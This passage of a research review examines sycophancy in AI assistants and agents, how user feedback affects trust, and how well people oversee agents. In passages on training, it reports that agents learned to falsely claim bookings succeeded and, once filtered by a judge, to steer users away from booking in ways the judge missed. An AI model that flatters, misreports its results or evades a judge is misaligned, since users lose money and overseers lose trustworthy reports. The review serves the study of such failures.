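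The three studies differ in whether users had a reason to suspect the chatbot's agreement. Carro's participants wanted a fact they were unsure about, so they could see that a chatbot that repeated their guess was useless. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no answer to check against, and support for their side of a conflict could seem impartial. In Sun and Wang's experiment, praise may have made the chatbot's change of opinion look like a tactic. This explanation fits all three results, but none of the studies tested it by varying both the type of question and the style of agreement.

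All of this evidence about trust comes from chat. If the explanation also holds for agents, an agent that calmly but falsely reports "Refundable ticket booked" would mislead Mara more than one that calls her itinerary brilliant, because she has no reason to suspect the message and can't easily check it during a meeting.

### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on a prediction that the AI can influence. In simplified form, if U(s) is how good a situation s turns out to be for the user, she rates

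E<sub>s∼b</sub>[U(s)],

the average value she expects given her belief b about the situation. The AI can raise this figure by improving the situation or by making her belief too optimistic. If the user learns what actually happened before rating, an optimistic description no longer helps.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and may expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. A customer, played by a language model, asked a shopping chatbot for advice and decided what to buy. In one version the customer rated the chatbot immediately, and in the other only after learning whether the product met their requirement. They prove that rating after the outcome helps even if the AI's own model simulates that outcome. Even when the simulation is wrong, the chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the customer, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot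 said.

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could get product details only by asking the chatbot. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if Mara paid $400 for a suitable ticket when the cheapest suitable one cost $350, her purchase would score 0.875.

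| | Training on immediate ratings | Training on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary ratings are a poor test. Before people knew the outcome, they were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, even though one was leading them into bad purchases. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference.

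The evidence is strong for this kind of shopping advice but weaker for sycophancy in general. On a separate sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on later ratings scored 0.667. The shoppers also chose from fixed questions and received prepared answers, and the chatbot only advised them. The method may suit agents better in one respect, because an agent's actions often have a real outcome to check. For example, Mara could rate the booking after the trip.

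### Other ways to reduce the incentive

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Whether that helps depends on how satisfaction is measured. Cheng and colleagues found that people were about 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic model, so a company that measured satisfaction by repeat visits could reward the same behaviour again. Asking Mara a month later whether the ticket did what she needed would be a better measure than counting how often she opens the app.

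A developer can also base rewards on outcomes that a pleasant message can't change. It could check the claim "ticket booked" against the airline's system, so that the agent would get no reward for announcing a booking that doesn't exist. But Kongsilp's customer service test showed that rewarding true outcomes isn't a complete solution. Such outcomes are also unavailable for much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to apologise to a friend.

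Automated judges can fill that gap, but they can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for desirable values such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value and, separately, with instructions that emphasised its opposite. On average, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of responses when trained towards the values and 36.9% when trained towards their opposites. The difference is modest, even though the researchers had picked values that were likely to cause trouble. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

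Williams and colleagues also tried using a judge to discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. Adding safety data to the training mix had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the mix. The safety data did improve the models' scores on standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was gone.

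### How current models score

Separate sycophancy tests are still useful because ordinary ratings can hide the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one called SycoDrift, with 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement when a model shouldn't agree. In October 2026 they reported results for 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some older ones. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This range shows that heavy sycophancy isn't inevitable in language models.

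The models were also less likely to correct users who seemed closed to disagreement. On average, they agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with such users, compared with 14.0% with users who seemed open to it.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that counted only unwarranted agreement would miss this. If Mara's agent objected to every fare she chose, it would score well on such a test but be useless to her.

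These tests cover only conversation. A model could correct Mara's mistaken beliefs in a chat and still hide a failed booking, so agents also need tests that compare their reports with what their tools returned.

### When memory makes it worse

A preference memory gives the model more information about what will please a user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, giving them a summary of each student. The summaries increased overly agreeable responses by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves.

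Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. A one-paragraph description of the user, placed just before her message, raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the description's match with the user and not just to the extra text. When a long technical conversation separated the description from the message, the increase was 3.87 points.

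Memory may affect a model's tone more than its judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information made seven of nine models more emotionally validating about moral dilemmas but didn't systematically change whom they blamed.

The way a system stores memories can contribute more to sycophancy than the personal information itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then counted how often a model that had answered a question correctly on its own switched to the answer the belief suggested. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science questions the rates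 were much lower, at 1.1% with the whole conversation and at most 3.7% with a memory system.

The main cause seems to be the step that turns a conversation into short notes, which keeps what the user believed but often loses the assistant's correction. Mem0, the system with the highest sycophancy rate, was sycophantic almost as often when the assistant had challenged the user's mistake (42.1%) as when the assistant had supported it (43.7%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. Storing the assistant's side as well, or a summary of the whole conversation, also reduced sycophancy.

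This experiment used chat, but an agent's memory could fail in the same way. Suppose Mara mentions that airline vouchers never expire, and the agent replies that hers will expire in a year. If the memory keeps only "vouchers never expire", the agent may later treat a voucher fare as safe for a trip she might postpone for 18 months. Unlike a preference, her claim should be stored as something she believed on a certain date, along with the correction. The agent should also check the airline's terms before it spends her money.

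## Whether giving feedback makes people trust a system more

Developers often hope that people will trust an agent more if they can correct it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of forecasting models and image classifiers, and the best-known experiments seem to contradict each other.

### Having a say in a decision

The hope that giving feedback increases trust has a basis in research on how people react to other people's decisions. Psychologists call the chance to give one's view before a decision "voice". *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes two studies of voice from the 1990s. In one, team members trusted a leader more, and were more confident that the decision was right, when the leader considered their input. In the other, people found a procedure fairer and trusted it more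 if they could contribute to it. In both, trust fell when the decision-maker ignored their input.

*Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007) found in two experiments that being able to voice their views had less influence on how people judged a procedure when their outcomes depended heavily on the authority. The paper suggests that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. If Mara's employer makes her book all her travel through the agent, a comment box may do little to make her trust it.

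People also seem to value voice when an algorithm makes the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research in which people considered the process fairer if they could contest the result, but which found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. So Mara may care more about being able to object than about knowing that someone at the company supervises the agent. Fairness isn't the same as trust, though, because an agent could give her every chance to object and still be bad at reading fare rules.

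### Adjusting an imperfect forecast

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its results slightly.

In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions. The researchers offered them a statistical model's forecasts and told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. When people could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could change 10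 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% chose it. The people who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
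| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The chance to change a forecast by two percentiles attracted almost as many people as the chance to change it by ten, even though two percentiles can do little to correct a typical error of 17.5. People seem to want some control but to care little how much they get. They also want control over human advice. In a further study, letting people make small changes raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

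The third study comes closest to measuring trust. Each of 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how accurate those forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. The first group was also more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. But the second group hadn't made any forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how badly they might do, which could explain some of the difference.

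Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same with a different task, predicting how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. When participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The charts made little difference. Of the participants who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. With 280 participants, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the charts.

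Being able to adjust a system's recommendations can also make people more confident than their adjustments justify. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people the maths test task and let them choose between recommendations from a model and from another person, which were about equally accurate. People chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and rated their confidence in their final predictions at 48 out of 100 rather than 41. However, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to adjust a recommendation when it was furthest from the truth.

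Most of these results concern reliance, which can increase without greater trust. Mara might be happy to use an agent she considers mediocre if she can fix its plans before they cost her anything. Control reduces what she stands to lose, so she needs less trust to use the agent. However, developers may offer control that makes no practical difference. If being able to adjust a forecast by two percentiles can win over forecasters, a seat map might persuade Mara to use an agent that still buys tickets refundable only as vouchers.

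### Correcting obvious mistakes

The 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues suggests the opposite. They had 153 people review 90 images in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 images. Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong. The others also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this second group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated.

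In Honeycutt and colleagues' study, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked the images, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections. If making corrections had no effect, differences this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The differences were still fairly small, with making corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

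The proposed explanation is that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Suppose a round has 24 correct images and 6 wrong ones, and judging each image takes 3 seconds. Someone who only judges the images spends 20% of the time on mistakes. Someone who also corrects the mistakes, taking another 12 seconds for each, spends 90 of 162 seconds on them, or 56%, even though the system is just as accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that people may have found making corrections annoying.

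The experiment couldn't show which part of the process lowered trust, because the people who made corrections had also heard that the system was learning. They might have judged it more harshly because they expected more of it.

### The 2026 experiments

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues published three experiments following up on this result. The first separated the two possible causes. It had 107 participants, and the face detector was right 80% of the time in every round. Half of the participants only marked the images, while the others also made corrections. Within each half, some were told that the system was learning and others that their answers would go to the researchers.

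Hearing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any of the ratings. This may be partly because people weren't very convinced of it. Their average agreement that the system used their feedback correctly was 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

The evidence that making corrections had an effect was also weak. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Making corrections had no significant effect on trust. For perceived accuracy, Honeycutt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.050 and treat it as not significant. Recalculating it from their other figures gives about 0.057. The only significant effect was that people who made corrections had a more negative view of how the system had changed, with a p-value just under 0.05.

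The results for perceived accuracy and perceived change are therefore almost equally strong, although only one is statistically significant. Testing several outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. With three independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 14%.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, but this relies on the 2020 study. The new experiment doesn't independently replicate that study, because two of its four groups reused the 2020 data. In 2020, making corrections affected trust and perceived accuracy but not perceived change, while in 2026 only the effect on perceived change was significant. The loss of trust could still be real, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect as large as the one in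 2020 about a third of the time.

In the second and third experiments, a system classified short passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had contributed most to its decision. One group gave the system no feedback. A second could correct the subject and rated how relevant the five words were. A third could also choose different words. The subject of a passage is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best indicate it. The system was again right 80% of the time in every round and never learned, although the groups that gave feedback were told that it did.

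The table compares the four experiments. In the first two columns, "feedback" means correcting the boxes instead of only marking the images.

| | 2020 study | 2026, Experiment 1 | 2026, Experiment 2 | 2026, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Task | Faces in images | Faces in images | Subject of a passage | Subject of a passage |
| Effect of feedback on trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
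| Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | Not significant (p ≈ 0.057) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Depended on true accuracy | Fell | Rose | Rose |

(The trust result in Experiment 3 is slightly uncertain. Its statistics correspond to 104 people, so it may include the 10 whom the researchers meant to exclude for poor accuracy.)

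The last row is striking because the system's true accuracy never changed in the 2026 experiments. But perceived accuracy rose even among people who gave no feedback on the passages, so the increase can't show what giving feedback does. Honeycutt and colleagues ran Experiment 3 partly to check whether the order of the passages had caused the increase in Experiment 2. When they varied the order, perceived accuracy still rose, but the round accounted for only 4.5% of the variation in people's estimates, down from 16.6% in Experiment 2. The original order may have contributed to the earlier increase, though the two experiments also had different participants.

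### Facts, preferences and visible errors

Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of feedback explains the mixed evidence. In their view, a user who gives feedback on a question with one right answer is repairing a faulty system and remembers the faults, whereas a user who gives feedback on something that is partly a matter of opinion is making the system match her own views more closely. They cite an earlier study of a tool that recommended academic papers, in which people who could adjust how it weighted its criteria found the same recommendations more relevant.

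Subjectivity is a plausible explanation, but Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary it on its own. The first experiment used images and the others used text. Everyone in the text experiments also saw the words behind the system's decisions, which may have made its mistakes easier to understand. The participants in Experiment 3 were computer science students, while those in the other experiments were online workers. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect of feedback differed between the image and text experiments. A borderline result in one experiment and no significant result in another doesn't establish a difference.

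The forecasting studies fit the explanation less well than Honeycutt and colleagues suggest. They group Dietvorst and colleagues' work with research on subjective feedback, but its participants were forecasting students' ranks on a maths test, which are facts. The participants couldn't see the true rank when they adjusted a forecast and may have felt that they were improving it, whereas someone who corrects a box around a dog's face knows that the system has failed. The forecasters could also earn more money by making good changes, while the people correcting boxes got no better result for themselves. Visible errors and personal benefit could explain the difference as well as subjectivity does.

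Some cases are easy to predict under any of these explanations. Suppose Mara's agent books her flight home for Wednesday when she asked for Thursday. She has to notice the mistake, explain it, wait for a new booking and check the new date. The next time she uses the agent, she may remember this more clearly than the ten trips it booked correctly. If the agent instead shows her a seat map and she picks an aisle seat, she gets something she wants without having to correct a mistake. Choosing the seat is unlikely to make her trust the agent less, and might make her like it more.

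The explanations lead to different predictions when the agent makes a mistake that Mara can't see. Suppose it offers her two fares and describes both as refundable, but both refund only in vouchers. Whether a fare is refundable in cash is a fact, but she can't see an error to correct. If people lose trust because they see errors, choosing between the fares could make her more confident in the booking even though both choices are wrong. An experiment could test this by keeping the agent and trip the same while separately varying whether people give feedback on a fact or a preference and whether they can see the right answer.

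Developers can make mistakes easier to correct without waiting for that experiment. In the image example, if each correction took an extra 2 seconds instead of 12, the user would spend 29% of her time on mistakes instead of 56%. Mara's agent could let her tap the wrong date and choose another instead of writing an explanation. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggested in 2020 that systems could learn from users' behaviour instead of asking for corrections. This would draw less attention to mistakes, but the agent would have to guess what the behaviour meant.

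### When feedback changes nothing

Asking for feedback and then ignoring it may be worse than not asking. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research from 2008 on software that learns from its users. When people felt that their feedback wasn't producing meaningful changes, they became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. Some of this frustration may come from users expecting larger and faster changes than the system can make.

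The 2020 experiment only partly supports this. Among the people who made corrections, those who saw the system improve were more likely than those who saw no change to believe that it used their feedback correctly, but they didn't trust it significantly more. Each group had only about 26 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

None of the systems in Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments learned from the participants. The researchers designed them this way to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better system, but it means the experiments can't show how people react when a correction works. Participants also had to review every item, whereas Mara can ignore small problems and complain only when something bothers her. Honeycutt and colleagues call for research on whether optional feedback has the same effects.

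A working agent could show Mara the results of her feedback in ways these systems couldn't. When she corrects the date, it can show her the new booking straight away. When she chooses an aisle seat, it can select one on her next trip and mention that she asked for it. If she sends a complaint that the developer may use for training, the agent may have no result to show her for months, if ever. Telling her that the agent "is learning from your feedback" would mislead her if it isn't. The 2026 face-detection experiment also found no sign that such a message makes people trust a system more.

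## Whether users' trust matches how reliable the agent is

Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether giving feedback raises or lowers trust, but neither change is good in itself. To tell whether Mara's trust is calibrated, a researcher has to compare what she accepts with what was right.

### Comparing right and wrong acceptances

Suppose a user reviews 100 results from an agent:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
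|---|---|---|---|
| **Right results** | 83 | 2 | 85 |
| **Wrong results** | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

She accepts 95% of the results but catches only 3 of the 15 errors. Of the results she accepts, 87% are right. If she had accepted everything unread, 85% would have been right, so her reviewing raised the accuracy of the results she accepts by about two percentage points.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a user's trust matches the agent's reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This user accepts 98% of right results and 80% of wrong ones, and the 18-point gap shows how well she tells them apart.

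Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to spot errors from her readiness to reject things. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI work. If H is the share of errors she catches and F is the share of right results she wrongly rejects, then

d′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(H) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(F) and k = −½[Φ<sup>−1</sup>(H) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(F)],

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that she distinguishes right from wrong better, and a higher k means that she accepts more readily. Here H is 0.20 and F is 0.024, so d′ is about 1.14 and k about 1.41.

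Suppose the developer adds a polished summary to each result, and she accepts 84 of the right results and 13 of the wrong ones. Her acceptance rate rises to 97%, and she would probably report more trust in a survey. But d′ is still about 1.15, so she is no better at judging the results. Meanwhile, k has risen to 1.69, and she now catches two errors instead of three. Whether that is over-reliance depends on the stakes. Accepting results this readily may be fine for choosing seats but not for paying for tickets.

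Even these figures can mislead, because a user may accept a result she would have chosen anyway, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a person's own first decision differed from the AI's. This is harder to do with agents. Mara delegates the booking to avoid choosing a fare herself, so she may have no first decision to compare with the agent's.

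### A better display that caught no more errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesign of the record that Magentic-UI, an agent interface, shows after finishing a task. The new display listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, showed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged the agent's answers, half of which were wrong, using the old display and the new one. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

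| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. One likely reason is that the marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly counted as met still got a green tick.

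The study had 12 participants, so the size of the change in confidence is very uncertain. Participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. But the result fits earlier work on AI advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving their decisions, and in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

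### Letting users edit plans and actions

People might judge an agent's reliability more accurately if they took part in its work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5. Each person worked through six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one at a time, some could do both, and the rest only watched.

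For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when participants trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a flawed one.

| What the user controlled | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the result | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 66% | 54% |
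| Actions | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Plan | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Plan and actions | 50% | 65% | 56% |

(The figures for trust in the result leave out tasks where a user's edits had made the plan worse.)

Letting people edit plans or correct actions didn't improve the calibration of their trust or significantly change their ratings on a trust questionnaire. Most people used the controls. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 did so at least once, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did.

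Three of the six original plans were flawed, and the scores for trust in the plan are as low as they would be if people had trusted every plan. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, the reported figures average out to 87% trust in both the flawed plans and the correct ones. These figures make people look more gullible than they were, because the agent completed the credit card task correctly more than 70% of the time when it followed that task's flawed plan unedited, so trusting the plan was often reasonable. Trust in the result is a fairer test. People who only watched scored 66%, compared with the 54% they would have scored by trusting every result, so they could tell good results from bad ones to some extent. People who had control were no better at it.

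Giving users control did change the results of some tasks. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan but often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting users correct its actions raised success from 6% to 23%. When setting an alarm, the agent also had a correct plan, but letting users edit it lowered success from 95% to 75%. Control helps when users can see something to fix, but users who expect to find a fault may damage a good plan. Having control also took users more mental effort.

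GPT-3.5 is old, no participant had real money at risk, and the bonus for a correct result was only five pence. A current agent would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

A smaller study from May 2026 raises the separate worry that people check less as they go on. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, had 13 people at an industry research lab correct faulty plans for a team of agents. Participants rated their trust at 3.62 out of 7 beforehand and 5.54 afterwards. However, the first question was about trusting information from language models in general, while the second was about trusting two tools that split or merge steps in a plan, so the figures don't show that trust in either one rose.

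The researchers also saw participants check intermediate results carefully at first, then accept plausible ones later as they hurried to finish, but didn't measure this decline. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so participants may have been tired. They were slightly less successful with the version that included the new tools (63.5% of tasks) than with the basic one (71.2%), so the fact that they liked and trusted the tools didn't mean the tools improved their work.

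### Errors that give no warning

Agents often make mistakes that have no visible signs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two others, and passed the checks but broke one of the requirements in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

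Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking users whether they are sure would be a poor way to tell if they had missed something. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked better. People who caught one hidden mistake and missed another generally said they had checked more thoroughly for the one they caught.

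A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Mara might read the fare rules closely on the trip after a bad booking, then go back to skimming after one good trip.

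### Showing users how often the agent has been right

Mara could more easily judge how much to trust the agent if she knew its record. The closest evidence comes from chatbots. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five science and logic questions with an AI assistant. It argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident in. The table shows how many students it talked out of that answer.

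| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers were no more sceptical of an assistant that had been wrong every time. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Repeated use therefore doesn't calibrate trust if users never find out whether the advice was right. In another experiment, students without feedback rated the worst assistant as wrong more often than the best one, but they followed its advice just as much.

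The table also shows that a good record can mislead users. After students had seen the assistant get four answers right, it persuaded two-thirds of them of something false. A record of how often an agent is right doesn't show whether its current answer is right. Mara would learn more from a record split by task, such as "domestic fares: 198 of 200 right; foreign refund terms: 31 of 40 right", because she could see where to check.

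It is unknown whether such a display would work with agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether showing people an agent's measured reliability calibrates their trust better than showing them the agent's own statements of confidence. *CRiDiT* (2026) tried a display with a trustworthiness score, an estimate of the user's trust and a warning when the two diverged. But it had 15 participants, five in each scenario, too few to establish whether the display helps.

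There is also little evidence about how users' trust changes over weeks or months. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed AI users through three rounds of data collection, suggests that their trust may have moved towards over-reliance on AI for complex technical tasks. It studied AI use in general, not agents whose actions users had to approve.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it requires

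Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse at supervising agents the more they use them. To catch a mistake, people have to know the task well, follow what the agent is doing and pay attention. They lose practice when they hand over the task, and long runs of success encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. When a rare failure comes, they are out of practice and not watching closely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

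Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Tired users approve plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim. If a developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, it will produce more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The best evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from medicine. Communications of the ACM describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year and concluded that early gains from AI had hidden an erosion of expertise. These studies make it plausible that people who supervise agents get worse at catching the agents' mistakes,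 but neither tested this.

People may instead check less because they learn where checking is worthwhile. Anthropic's autonomy study found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment also said they matched their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. This is sensible if they judge the risks correctly. For example, Mara should spend longer checking a $900 fare than a seat.

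The evidence doesn't show that experience with AI makes people better at finding its errors. In the programming experiment, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no significant difference. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with more experience of automatic assistants had slightly worse calibrated trust in the results (a correlation of −0.20). These findings don't confirm that using agents erodes skill, since people with more experience may have differed in other ways from the start. But the Python result supports keeping up one's own skill in the task.

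Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why people would fail to adapt. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because using an explanation takes attention and judgement. The redesigned display for Magentic-UI gives some support to this second argument.

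They propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that deploy agents, including these:

| Remedy | How it works |
|---|---|
| Decide first | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Ask for reasons | At a high-stakes step, the system asks what assumption her approval rests on |
| Review in batches | The agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together |
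| Practise without AI | People regularly do the underlying task themselves |
| Limit fatigue | The organisation schedules breaks and moves people between tasks |
| Separate roles | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval |

Most of these come from research on other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them on agents, and they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Several also suit a company better than an individual. Mara, for example, books her own trips, so she can't rotate the task with anyone. But she could write "cash refund, under $400" before she sees any fares, then compare the agent's choice with that. The software could check the price for her.

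### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants but probably not a travel agent like Mara's. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The Article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) distinguishes such formal oversight from effective oversight, which takes expertise that people gain through practice.

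Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally set to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers should therefore check which date currently applies to their kind of system.

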